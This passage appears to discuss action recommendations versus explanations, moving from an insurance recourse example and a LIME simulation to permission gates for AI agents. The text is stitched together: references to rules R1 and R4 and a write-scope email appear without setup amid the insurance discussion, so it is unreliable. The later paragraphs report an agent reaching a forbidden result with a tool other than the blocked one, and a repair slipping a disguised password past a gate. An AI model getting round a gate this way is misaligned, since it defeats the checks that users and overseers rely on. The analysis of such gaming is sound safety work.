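3. She can now calculate u(x′) and u(x), and finds that x′ is at least as good.
4. She therefore makes the same change as she would have made after the original explanation.

This shows that a suitable recommendation exists for each customer, but the insurer still has to find it. The insurer sees a customer's features but not how hard each change would be for her. After a full explanation, one customer might take a driving course while another with the same record installs a tracking device, and a single recommendation cannot lead to both. Vo and colleagues therefore also assume that customers with the same features who receive the same explanation respond alike. The insurer can make this assumption more realistic by first asking customers about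 their preferences.

Other explanations can mislead people by exaggerating what a change would achieve. LIME is a popular method that approximates a model with a simple formula. In a simulation with 100 customers, its explanations led 95% of them to make changes that left them worse off. Recommendations harmed nobody, but this follows from the assumptions about how customers behave. Citing only R1 for the write-scope email would mislead a user in the same way, because R4 also blocks the email.

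A checked repair is an action recommendation for a gate, since it specifies a new call and the true verdict on it. But an agent can also write a different call instead of making the recommended one or doing nothing. In one test by Lian and colleagues, an agent reached the forbidden result with a tool that was neither the blocked one nor the one in the hint.

The proof also defines harm as the customer's own loss, so it does not rule out gaming. Under that definition, a repair that gets a disguised password past the gate would not harm the agent's user.

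Finally, like most work on recourse, the theorem covers only what people do to get a better decision, not whether they can dispute the one they received.
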